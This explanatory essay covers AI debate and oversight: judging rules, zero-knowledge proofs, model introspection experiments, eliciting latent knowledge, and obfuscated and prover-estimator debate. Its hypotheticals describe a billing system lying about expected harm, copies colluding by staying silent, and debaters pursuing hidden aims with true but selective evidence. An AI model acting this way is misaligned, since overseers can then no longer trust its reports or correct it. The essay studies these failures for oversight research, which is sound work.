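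Dividing the amount equally can waste information, because it treats the two parties' claims as equally strong. In the second row of the table, for example, an arbitrator who hears nothing from either side should be 80% confident that B is right. Block and Parker's result suggests that human judges of AI debates may need explicit instructions about who loses when neither debater produces the decisive fact. Judges could follow such an instruction without working out what the silence means, but whoever writes it needs to know which debater had access to the fact.

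*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) finds, unlike Shin, that neither procedure is always better. It weighs the parties' superior information against the neutrality of an idealised investigator. In its model, an adversarial court looks at the difference between the most favourable evidence from each side, while an inquisitorial court averages the evidence it gathers. Debate resembles the adversarial court because each debater chooses the evidence that helps it most.

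### A rule for choosing the winner

In many disputes, both sides have some true evidence, and what matters is how much each has in total. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) ask what rule a judge should announce in advance so that the side that ought to win usually does. They model an argument as an action that a debater can take only in some scenarios. The judge knows which arguments would be available in each scenario, but not which scenario is real.

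In their main example, a politician wants to know whether past minimum wage rises more often came with higher or lower productivity. Two economists argue for opposite answers, and each must submit four historical cases, which the politician checks. The politician believes that 32 cases support one side and 8 support the other, but doesn't know which side has 32. Both economists can easily find four genuine cases, so the politician learns nothing from checking them.

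The politician can learn more by adding an arbitrary requirement, such as a rule that favours cases from countries whose names have seven letters. Name length has nothing to do with productivity, but the economist with 32 cases is more likely to have some that qualify. This lets the politician test how many cases each side has without looking at them all.

The best way to do this depends on what the economists know about each other. If each knows which cases the other could use, the politician can randomly highlight some of the sets of four cases they could submit, giving each set a 0.45% chance. An economist with 32 cases can form 35,960 sets, of which about 162 are highlighted on average, while one with 8 cases can form only 70, of which about 0.3 are. A highlighted set beats one that isn't. For each pair of highlighted sets, the politician tosses a coin in advance to decide which wins.

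Suppose the economist who ought to lose has Y highlighted sets and the one who ought to win has X. The chance that no single set of the second economist's beats all of the first's is:

(1 − 2^(−Y))^X

With Y = 1 and X = 10, this is one in 1,024. Heckett and Conitzer calculate that the wrong economist would win the minimum-wage debate at most 0.0035% of the time. The method works because the economist with more cases can see what the other might submit and choose a set that beats it.

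If the economists don't know each other's cases, neither can choose a submission in this way. The politician can instead rank all possible submissions at random and announce that the higher-ranked one wins. Each economist then submits the highest-ranked set available, which requires no knowledge of the other side. If the side that ought to win has W possible submissions and the other has L, the wrong side holds the highest-ranked one with probability:

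L / (W + L)

In the minimum-wage example, this is 70 / 36,030, or about 0.19%.

| | Each side knows what the other can submit | Each side knows only what it can submit itself |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Highlight some submissions at random and choose winners among them in advance | Rank all submissions at random, and the higher one wins |
| Error in the minimum-wage example | At most 0.0035% | At most 0.19% |
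| Error bound as the ratio W/L grows | Falls faster than 1 over any power of the ratio | Falls in proportion to 1 over the ratio |

No rule can remove this disadvantage in general. Heckett and Conitzer construct a game in which the right side can use any of m arguments, while the wrong side has a random n of them, and the right side can't tell which. The wrong side chooses an argument as if all m were available and uses it if it is available, which happens with probability n/m. Under any rule, this strategy gives the wrong side at least an n/(2m) chance of winning, averaged over which debater ought to lose. Even if the right side has 100 times as many arguments, that chance is at least 0.5%.

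More evidence can even hurt the side that ought to win when the other side's evidence is hidden. In a debate with the rules of rock-paper-scissors, each side holds one move, and the right side always holds the one that beats the other. If the right side holds rock, it can infer that the other side has scissors, and it always wins. If the right side instead gets all three moves, it can no longer work out which move the other side holds, and the wrong side wins at least one time in six, whatever rule the judge uses. When both sides can see each other's moves, giving the right side more options never hurts it.

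These results assume a milder kind of private information than in the case of the unseen coin. In both of Heckett and Conitzer's settings, each debater knows whether it should win, and in the second the only thing it doesn't know is what the other could submit. The favourable results also require that the debater that should win has much more to show. If both debaters can say the same things in every scenario, swapping which of them should win leaves the game unchanged, so the wrong debater wins half the time under any rule. Two debaters who can only make unsupported assertions about a coin are in this position.

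The rules are also hard to use on a large scale. The judge needs a good idea of the possible scenarios, and the minimum-wage debate requires a table of winners with roughly 65 million rows and 65 million columns. Deciding whether a rule with no errors exists is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Heckett and Conitzer also assume that the judge can enforce any rule it chooses, but in a debate with several turns, the judge sees only the replies the debaters give, so it can't reward them for how they would have answered something else.

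### When the arguer must keep its proof secret

An arguer may have a legitimate reason to withhold its evidence. In one example from *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, an AI system has designed a drug whose chemical structure is a trade secret, and is trying to convince a business partner that the drug has the claimed properties. The structure is the witness that would prove the claim. The partner would need a sample to test the drug independently, but could work out the structure from that sample.

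The paper examines whether a debate can establish such a claim while keeping the witness secret. If both debaters receive the witness, a dishonest one could pass it to the judge. The alternative is to give it only to the arguer, so the paper studies what an opponent without it can contribute.

It uses a simplified problem, a table with 2ᵐ rows and m columns of random zeros and ones. Each row stands for a possible molecule and each column for a test, and a zero means the molecule passes that test. The arguer claims that some molecule passes every test, and the label of that row is the witness. Anyone with the label can check the row quickly. Each row has a 1 in 2ᵐ chance of being all zeros, so searching for one without the label is hopeless when m is large.

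Suppose the table has no such row. A dishonest arguer can choose a row at random and behave exactly as an honest arguer would if that row were all zeros. The judge can detect this only by looking up the row, which it can't do without the label. A judge that reliably accepts true claims and rejects false ones must therefore usually learn the secret label when the claim is true.

Adding an opponent without the witness doesn't change this. The judge could run the opponent's program itself, send the arguer the messages the opponent would have sent, and reach the same verdict. The debate then becomes an ordinary check of a single arguer, with the same chances of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim and the same risk of revealing the witness. No check of a single arguer can be both reliable and private for this problem, so no debate with such an opponent can be both.

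The opponent can still save the judge work, because a judge that runs the opponent's program has to do the opponent's computation as well as its own. But the opponent provides no information that the judge couldn't have obtained by doing that work. Debate may still catch lies, but the result shows that, for some claims, it can do so only if honest arguers reveal enough for the opponent and the judge together to recover the secret.

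Several conditions limit the result:

- The table's entries behave like independent random bits, and nobody can learn an entry without naming its row. Real molecules may have patterns that a checker could use.
- The honest opponent's program has to run in polynomial time, since the judge must be able to run it. The result doesn't cover an opponent with more time than that.
- The result concerns a general method that would work for every problem of this type. Particular claims may still have a private check.

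The limits on the dishonest players matter less. The result holds even if the debate only has to withstand opponents and arguers with limited computing time, and even if an honest arguer only has to beat an honest opponent.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* also describes a way around the problem. Whoever supplies the facts, such as the laboratory that runs the tests, attaches a digital signature to each answer. Anyone can check a signature without repeating the test. The arguer can then use a cryptographic proof to show that it has a molecule and a full set of genuine signed results, without revealing either. This works without an opponent, under a standard cryptographic assumption, but the judge has to trust the laboratory to sign only true results and protect its signing key.

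Signatures would solve the coin problem if a trusted device recorded the coin and signed the result. But signatures alone don't reveal evidence the arguer leaves out. If the billing system showed signed results from 50 successful tests, the programmer would know the results were genuine, but not whether the system had also run ten tests that failed. The programmer would need a signed list of every test, or some other way to know how many there were.

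### Whether a stronger judge does better

A judge far more capable than the arguer would still put heads at 50% if it had no evidence about how the unseen coin landed. With only the 80% photograph, it could justify at most 80% confidence. In Christiano's terms, such a judge doesn't dominate the arguer, because an observer who learned that the judge put heads at 50% and the arguer privately believed tails would side with the arguer.

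Greater ability does help when the fact can be inferred from other evidence. A stronger judge might notice that the supplier's recent invoices no longer include a storage charge and infer that the archive is about to close. But an opponent as capable as the billing system could infer this too if it had the same invoices, so the closure would not count as private information.

We could define the trusted judge as someone who has seen the coin. The false claim of "heads" would then be exposable under the trusted-judge standard but not under the opponent standard. This is a reasonable way to record that the claim was false and that the arguer knew it. The definition doesn't help the limited judge unless such a person exists and can report what they saw.

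Whoever can give a judge access to information can often give an opponent the same access. If the company keeps a record of every message its billing system receives, either the judge or the opponent could find the supplier's notice there. The opponent could show the notice to the programmer, who would not have to trust anyone's verdict. This works only if the record exists before the dispute begins and the billing system cannot alter it. Facts about an AI system's internals are harder to share because there may be no comparable record that another party can read.

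A trusted judge has an advantage when the evidence must stay confidential. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* gives another example, in which an employer needs to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights but has no right to see the medical records. A physician can read the records and report only the conclusion. An opponent who saw the same records could not use them to persuade the employer without disclosing them. The employer would have to rely on the physician's competence and honesty, with no independent way to check the conclusion.

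## An AI system's knowledge of its own internals

In Case C, the billing system falsely states that it expects no harm from its code change, although its own processing had rated the loss of needed records as likely. The opponent is in the same position as with the unseen coin, unless it can find out about the rating and show it to the programmer.

It is also unclear whether the system "knows" about the rating, because a network can contain information that it cannot put into words. If the billing system can report its rating, it could have answered honestly but gave a false answer. If it can't, the answer is still false, but rewarding honesty would not have produced a true one.

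### Whether a model can predict itself

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person notices without watching their own behaviour. The equivalent for a language model is introspection, which means reporting facts about itself that it knows by some means other than observing its own outputs.

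Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on examples of that behaviour. A typical question gave a prompt and asked what the second character of the model's response would be, and the model had to answer without writing the response first. The team trained one model on thousands of examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same number and kind of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model's knowledge of itself came only from such examples, the second should have predicted the first model's behaviour about equally well. On types of prompt that neither had seen in this training, the first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did.

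| Model whose behaviour is in question | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model had the advantage when predicting itself, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More examples didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%. The team also changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about the model itself. GPT-4o's predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

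The ability was narrow, though. The models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about a long output, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether hints or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway their answers, which matters more to an overseer. Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 76.5% of the time.

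Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out internally what they would write and then picking out the second character. If so, this knowledge is private from different models but not from a copy of the same one. A copy of Llama could run the same simulation and predict Llama as well as Llama does.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Binder's comparison did not control for how similar the two models were. They tested 21 openly available models on pairs of sentences in which one was grammatical and the other was not. For each pair, they measured which sentence the model gave a higher probability, then asked it which was better English. If a model introspects, its answers should correlate more strongly with its own probabilities than with those of a very similar model, such as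 the same model trained from a different random start. They found no such advantage, and the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment on predicting the next word gave the same result. These models had no special training in predicting themselves, so models may lack this skill by default but be able to learn it.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition, which requires only that a model describe an internal state accurately and that the state help cause the description. Its example is a model that writes a sentence and then infers its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection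 in AI*, found that models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. A model was also no better at judging its own temperature than other models were at judging it.

Song and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which a model introspects only if its method of learning about its own state is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. This is close to the opponent standard seen from the arguer's side. If a model can't introspect in this sense, an outside opponent with the same amount of computation can learn as much about the model's state as the model can report.

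### Reports about a state of the moment

Binder's questions are about what a model tends to do, whereas Case C is about a state the system was in during one piece of work, which another copy may never have been in. Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic tested models' reports of such states in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using a method called concept injection. He recorded a model's activations in response to a prompt about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the remaining pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. He could check the answer because he knew what he had injected.

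Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept on about 20% of trials when the injection used the best layer and strength. The publicly released models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. Injecting the same patterns didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

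The failures are just as relevant to Case C. When Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model once said it detected nothing, then added that the ocean remained calm. The injected concept had influenced the model's words even though the model reported not detecting it. The billing system could make its false statement in the same way, without any plan to deceive.

Lindsey also tested reports about intentions. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model normally called the word an accident. But if he injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations from before the answer, it accepted the word as intended. The report therefore depended partly on the model's earlier state, as a real report of an intention should. But he could also alter that state to make the model claim an intention it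 had not formed itself.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that success on the injection test requires a model to monitor its own states, since it might only detect that something is unusual. They added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. Even when the possible answers included the text as the cause, the models couldn't reliably distinguish the prompts from real injections. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude model Lindsey used. If their explanation is right, the ability would be of little use in Case C, because rating a risk is an ordinary part of the billing system's work and there would be nothing unusual to detect.

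*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed. The experiments support a narrow and unreliable ability, and they provide little evidence about models much more capable than those tested. The two most capable models Lindsey tested generally did best, so the ability may grow as models improve.

### What a network contains and what it can report

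A model's failure to report a state doesn't mean the information is missing. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested both what a model could report and what information its activations contained, using the same trials. They gave a language model nine numbered sentences, altered its activations while it processed one of them, and asked which one. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that outsiders apply to a network's activations, to answer the same question.

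| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion words or word pieces | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, an outsider with a probe could detect something about the model's state that the model could not report. Even in the finished model, the gap between the probe and the model's own reports depended on where the researchers made the change. When they altered a slightly later layer, the accuracy of the model's reports fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. A probe reached 37.2% accuracy, which is better than chance, even on an untrained network.

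An opponent in Case C would find this much harder. The researchers altered the activations themselves, with a change four times as large as a typical activation, and trained each probe on 288 examples for which they knew the answer. To train a probe for "the system expects harm", someone would need examples in which they knew what the system expected.

A probe can also seem to detect a belief when it is detecting the topic. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Classifiers given only the input text predicted the labels about as well or better. Similarly, a probe for expected harm might respond to the word "delete" in the proposal, which the opponent could already see.

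### A reporter that says what people would believe

Suppose the system's processing does contain the knowledge that records will go missing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is about getting a system to report such knowledge. In its main example, Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, uses a camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. People watch the predicted videos and favour actions that seem to keep the diamond safe.

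Some of those actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still show a diamond. The predictor could hardly predict the video correctly without representing the tampering somewhere, but no observer could see it.

The researchers consider adding a reporter, a part of the network that uses the predictor's processing to answer questions. People can train it only on cases in which they are sure of the answer, such as those in which a weak AI system tampers with the camera in an obvious way. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases:

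- **A direct translator** turns the predictor's knowledge into human terms and reports it.
- **A human simulator** works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when people can't tell what happened, which is when the answer matters most. If the diamond were gone but people couldn't tell, the direct translator would say that it is gone, and the human simulator would say that it is safe. If the people who wrote the training answers made mistakes, the human simulator would score better than the direct translator, because it would make the same mistakes.

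Translation can be difficult because the predictor may have no concept of "the diamond". It might instead track what is at every point in space, so the translator would have to work out whether any point inside the room contains the diamond. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the work, describes mapping between an AI system's picture of the world and a person's as the core difficulty.

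Better-informed people would help only up to a point. One person could secretly plan a trick and supply the right answer, so that training penalises a reporter that simulates a fooled observer. The reporter could instead simulate a person who checks for every known trick. Debate or amplification could teach people about more tricks, but Christiano and colleagues argue that this would not be enough in the worst case, even if both methods worked as intended. Training a predictor may produce knowledge using far fewer resources than any process that explains the knowledge to people, so people might be unable to understand some tampering even with comparable resources.

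An equal-access opponent faces the same limit. It may share the predictor's knowledge but lack the computing time to turn it into an argument the judge can follow. If people train the opponent by rewarding answers they find correct, it may learn to tell them what they would have believed anyway.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* covers only plain facts about the outside world, not what an AI system is "trying" to do. The programmer could likewise ask whether the change will delete a record the company must keep, instead of asking what the system expects. An honest "yes" would be reason enough to reject the change, even if nobody understood how the loss would happen. The company could then avoid the damage without checking the system's claim about its own expectations.

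### Using a copy as the opponent

The opponent could be a second copy of the billing system. It would have the same weights, and so the same skills and habits, but not the messages the arguer received or the intermediate results of the arguer's work on this change. Someone with a record of every input and random choice could recreate the rating by running the copy through the same steps, but without a complete record, the rating could stay private.

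In an online discussion of debate, one commenter objected that copies of a model don't necessarily know what each other knows. Two copies racing to solve different puzzles would concentrate on their own, even if they could see each other's puzzles and thinking. Similarly, a debater might spend its effort on its own case and never study its opponent's. Another participant replied that the debaters would share activations as well as weights, so in effect one model would do the thinking and the researchers would consult it twice, once for each side. This participant was uncertain about such details, but more uncertain about whether the general approach would work at all.

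Shared activations would give the opponent the results of the arguer's thinking without requiring it to repeat that thinking, but the opponent might not be able to use them. When Rubin and colleagues tested their model early in training, its activations encoded the location of the altered sentence, but it still answered at chance.

Even an opponent that could read the rating would still have to convince the programmer, who can't read activations and would hear only two conflicting assertions. The opponent would do better to find out which conditions in the software produced the rating and point to them in the code, where the programmer can check them. This won't work if the rating comes from thousands of weak patterns that match no particular line of code.

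A copy may also share the system's reason for hiding the rating. The opponent standard assumes a critic that tries to win, but training has to produce that critic. Suppose training has given both copies an aim that the deletion would serve. If the opponent values winning by exposing the danger at 1 and the deletion at 3, it does better by staying silent and losing. Raising the reward for winning would help only if the opponent gives that reward enough weight. The programmer would see two systems agree that the change is safe, just as they would if it were safe.

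Binder and colleagues warn that introspective models might coordinate with copies of themselves without communicating. Their self-prediction training produced no clear improvement on a test of such coordination, but they used models from 2024.

An opponent from a different developer would be less likely to share a hidden aim, but it would also know less about the arguer. In Binder's experiment, GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior less accurately than Llama did, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model.

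### Questioning earlier copies

In cross-examination, a debater questions separate copies of its opponent from earlier in the debate and shows the judge any inconsistency. Barnes and colleagues proposed it to counter debaters who use vague wording and decide later what they meant. A copy taken when the debater made the claim can't base its answer on which meaning later turns out to be convenient.

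In theory, this extends what a debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long. Complexity theorists believe that NEXP is larger. To see where the extra power comes from, suppose Alice claims that three colours are enough to colour a map of 2¹⁰⁰ regions so that no two neighbouring regions match. A short program can list any region's neighbours, but nobody could write down the whole colouring.

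In an ordinary debate, Bob could name two neighbouring regions and ask for their colours. Alice would give two different colours, whether or not a valid colouring exists. With cross-examination, Bob asks one copy of Alice about the first region and another copy about the second, and neither copy hears the other's question. If the copies answer without randomness, their answers come from one fixed list of colours. When no valid colouring exists, every such list gives some pair of neighbours the same colour. Bob finds that pair, and the judge only has to check that the regions are neighbours and the colours match.

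Copies can also stop a debater from choosing convenient "random" events, which was a weakness of the 2018 game. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in which each debater asks an isolated copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. The result is random as long as either number was, so neither debater can control it alone.

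Cross-examination catches a debater whose story changes with the question, but it is much weaker against a lie that takes only one short answer. If the opponent asks ten copies of the billing system whether they expect harm, all ten can say "no" without coordinating. Questions that need detail are more promising, such as how many records of a given type the change will delete. To stay consistent, a copy that gives a false figure has to guess which false figure the others will give, unless the system chose one before it was copied. The timing of the copying also matters, because a copy made before the system rated the risk has no rating to reveal, and one made afterwards may have the same reason as the original to hide it.

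### Reading the internals directly

The easiest information to access is the system's written reasoning, the text many models produce before answering. But this text omits a good deal. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that when researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt, models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

Tools that examine a model's activations don't rely on what the model writes. The opponent can use their output as evidence, like the blurred photograph in the coin example, if the judge knows how often the tools are right. Someone has to measure that error rate on cases where the truth is known, and a system that hides things may behave differently on those cases.

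Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether wider access helps investigators in practice. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models favour, including things they favour by mistake. Reward models are the AI systems that score responses during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it.

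The result is encouraging for an opponent with access to internals, but the successful teams used several methods, including searches of the training data, so the exercise doesn't show how much reading activations helped. The teams also had many chances to notice the objective because it influenced the model's behaviour in many situations, whereas a single rating during one billing change leaves much less evidence. The organisers could confirm that the teams were right because they had planted the objective themselves.

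### Honest answers with another aim

All these remedies depend on finding something false. Holland and colleagues examine a debater that says nothing false enough to lose but still pursues a hidden aim. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, but one debater also wants the judge to conclude that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can use true evidence to prove the bridge is unsafe, favouring evidence that suggests neglect. The judge reaches the correct verdict, and the debater also achieves its hidden aim.

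They analyse this in the protocol with the shared random numbers. The arguer reports a probability for each of T steps in a computation, and the opponent can challenge any report that is too far from the truth. The arguer also knows a hidden fact with two possible values. It shifts every report up by a small amount Δ for one value and down by Δ for the other. If the shift is small enough, the arguer's chance of winning against an honest opponent barely changes:

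Δ < 1/(16d)

Here d is larger for computations in which small errors have more effect on the final answer. The amount of information the transcript reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until nothing is left to reveal. Doubling the length of the debate therefore doubles this minimum, even though no single report is bad enough to challenge.

The proposed remedy lets the opponent challenge the average error over the last W reports. A persistent shift then becomes detectable at about 1/(d√W). The window must exceed 256 reports before this guarantee covers any of the shifts that were safe under the original rule, and a longer window gives the judge more work.

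The analysis is theoretical, and the only hidden aim it considers is revealing information about a side question. The gap it identifies also applies to other hidden aims, because many tasks have more than one correct answer. Suppose the billing system can choose among five safe code changes and picks the one that will make a harmful change easier to hide next month. If it says only that its chosen change is safe, its argument contains no flaw for an opponent to show or a trusted judge to find.

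## Errors that neither side can find

In Case B, the opponent can read the code, the inputs and every step of the billing system's argument, and it has as much computing time as the system used. If the system had run every combination and listed every result, the opponent could rerun them and point to the first result that differed. Suppose instead that the system sorted the combinations into 100 groups and gave a general reason why each group is safe. One reason is wrong, and there is time to test only one group before the programmer has to decide. The opponent has seen thousands of similar changes and is confident that this one will delete needed records, but neither it nor the billing system can tell which group contains the error.

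The opponent has equal access to the facts but can't find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano found this problem in debates between people and called it the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020).

### Icebergs, trains and a ball on a string

The debates continued the physics experiments of Barnes and colleagues. By then, the team had screened the judges for attention and critical reasoning and had tightened the rules further, for instance to stop dishonest debaters from asking the same question forever.

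Dishonest debaters could still defend a wrong answer by breaking it into many plausible subclaims. The team believed it could build such an argument for every physics question it was studying, including ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In one argument, the wrong answer "It speeds up" followed from answering "yes" to two subquestions, and each "yes" rested on further subquestions. At the early branches, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and the only apparent way to find it was to check every subclaim. The team had not systematically tested whether other experts could do better.

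Honest arguments could also be long, and Barnes and Christiano give two examples that each had about 30 subclaims with less than half of the argument written out. At the points where the judge would have to decide, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which the team thought was probably unreasonable.

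These arguments are long because an expert's reasons often come from experience. A physicist may see at once that an approach to a problem will work, but has to replace that intuition with many small steps to explain it to a layperson. The physicist may be no better than anyone else at finding a mistake among those steps.

### Spreading one error over many steps

Barnes and Christiano describe how to build an obfuscated argument. The debater picks a subclaim that supports the wrong answer, sounds like something an honest debater would say, and has about a 50% chance of being true. The debater then defends that subclaim in the same way, and so on.

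Their example from logic shows why this works. "P ⇒ Q" means that P implies Q, and it is false only when P is true and Q is false. Suppose Alice wants to prove F, which is false. She picks three unrelated statements, A, B and C, each of which is 50% likely to be true as far as either debater knows. She claims that A is true and that A ⇒ F, then supports each claim with two more. Exactly one of the four resulting steps is false:

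| What is actually the case | The false step |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false and B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A is true and C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true and C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

Each row has a 25% chance of being the real one. Splitting every step again doubles the number of steps and halves the chance that any particular step is false. After seven rounds of splitting, there are 128 steps. Alice can do this without knowing where the error is, as long as she uses statements that neither debater can settle.

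### What a spot check can show

If an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks one step at random finds the error 1% of the time. In the other 99%, the step is correct, just as it would be in a sound argument.

Suppose the judge begins by thinking it equally likely that all 100 steps are right and that exactly one is wrong. If n different steps pass the check, the judge's confidence that the argument is sound should be:

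1 / (1 + (100 − n)/100)

| Steps checked, all correct | Chance of having found an error if there was one | Confidence that the argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 52.6% |
| 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 90 | 90% | 90.9% |

The debaters' statements don't help the judge either. An honest opponent of a flawed argument says it contains an error they can't locate, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument.

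The opponent's failure to find an error would be informative if the judge knew the opponent could have found one. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a published product of two primes. A fast test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. An honest debater proves that the test works and reports its result. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows one of these claims is false, but reliably identifying which one would amount to factoring the number.

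They don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could persuade the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring, so an opponent would probably have found any mistake in it. The physics arguments have no such obvious difference in difficulty. An expert may sense that an argument is needlessly messy but be unable to justify that suspicion to a layperson.

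### When the arguer planted the error

Suppose Alice multiplies two 300-digit primes and publishes only the product. She argues that the product is prime by dividing the possible factors up to its square root into 100 ranges and claiming that none contains a factor. Alice knows which range contains the smaller prime because she chose the primes. Bob can run the fast primality test and learn that she is wrong, but he can't find that range.

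If someone else had made the number and kept the factors secret, this would be an obfuscated argument. But Alice made it, so she knows the factors, which are private information because everyone else sees only the product.

Bob has the same difficulty whether Alice planted the error or neither side knows where it is, but the remedies differ. If Alice planted it, a record of her work would show where it is, and examining her internals might too. If neither side knows, Alice has no such knowledge to uncover, so penalising her for hiding it makes no sense.

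### Writing out the whole argument

One repair is to make every step small enough for the opponent to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up to the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, describes the protocol and uses the example of an AI system reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher's instructions call for judgments such as whether a study has clear methodological flaws.

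1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step, predicting what a person would say wherever the instructions call for human judgment.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. Alice wins if it is correct, and Bob wins if it is not.

Bob can always find an error because he can go through the steps one by one. The honest debater needs only slightly more computing time than the task itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited time.

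However, Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge, and an AI system may have learned shortcuts that take far longer to explain than to use. If it solves a problem in 1,000 steps of its own, and each takes 1,000 steps a person could judge to justify, the full argument would have a million steps. If Alice instead wrote out her own 1,000 steps, and then explained only the one that Bob challenged, she would write 2,000. But Bob might not know which of the first 1,000 to challenge, so the obfuscated arguments problem would return.

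The 2024 follow-up explores a way for Bob to use planted problems himself. If Alice says she can tell which ranges contain a factor, Bob makes a new number from primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice about it. A wrong answer would show that she was bluffing. This works only if Bob can create a similar problem along with its solution, which is too hard for some problems, and if the copy can't tell it from a real one. A commenter also pointed out that the copy could answer "I don't know". The reply conceded that nobody yet knew how to show that the two problems were similar enough for that answer to count against Alice.

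### Making the arguer find the opponent's mistake

Prover-estimator debate changes who has to find the error. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explains the method in plain terms, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a corrected version of the theory.

Alice, the prover, answers a question and breaks her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true, including how they depend on one another, rather than choosing one to attack. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She breaks that subclaim down further, and the process repeats until a human judges the last one.

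In the final round, Alice's reward is:

direction × (outcome − Bob's estimate)

The direction is +1 if Alice said Bob's estimate was too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The outcome is 1 if the judge finds the subclaim true and 0 if not. In earlier rounds, Alice earns points if she correctly predicts the direction of any inconsistency between Bob's estimate for a claim and what his estimates for its subclaims imply. Bob loses the points she gains, and the stakes rise each round.

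Suppose Alice's answer is true only if all 100 of its subclaims are true, and Bob says that exactly one is false but he has no idea which. He therefore gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and the answer a 0% chance.

| What is actually the case | Alice's best move | Her average reward in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| One subclaim is false and neither knows which | No move beats a guess | 0 |
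| One subclaim is false and only Alice knows which | Pick it and say "too high" | 0.99 |
| All the subclaims are true and Alice knows it | Pick any and say "too low" | 0.01 |

In the first row, saying "too low" gains Alice 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses her 0.99 in the remaining case. The gains and the loss cancel out, so an obfuscated argument earns her nothing and Bob never has to find the error.

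The second row shows why planted errors remain a problem. A commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the protocol assumes two similar models with the same abilities. He thought Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from Bob if Bob could also see her thoughts or context, but that some condition of the form "B knows what A knows" was unavoidable.

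### Stability and the two guarantees

In the last row of the table, Bob is completely wrong about the answer but only 1% wrong about each subclaim, so Alice can hardly penalise him. This is a problem for honest arguers. The protocol therefore requires arguments whose conclusions are less sensitive to small errors in their subclaims.

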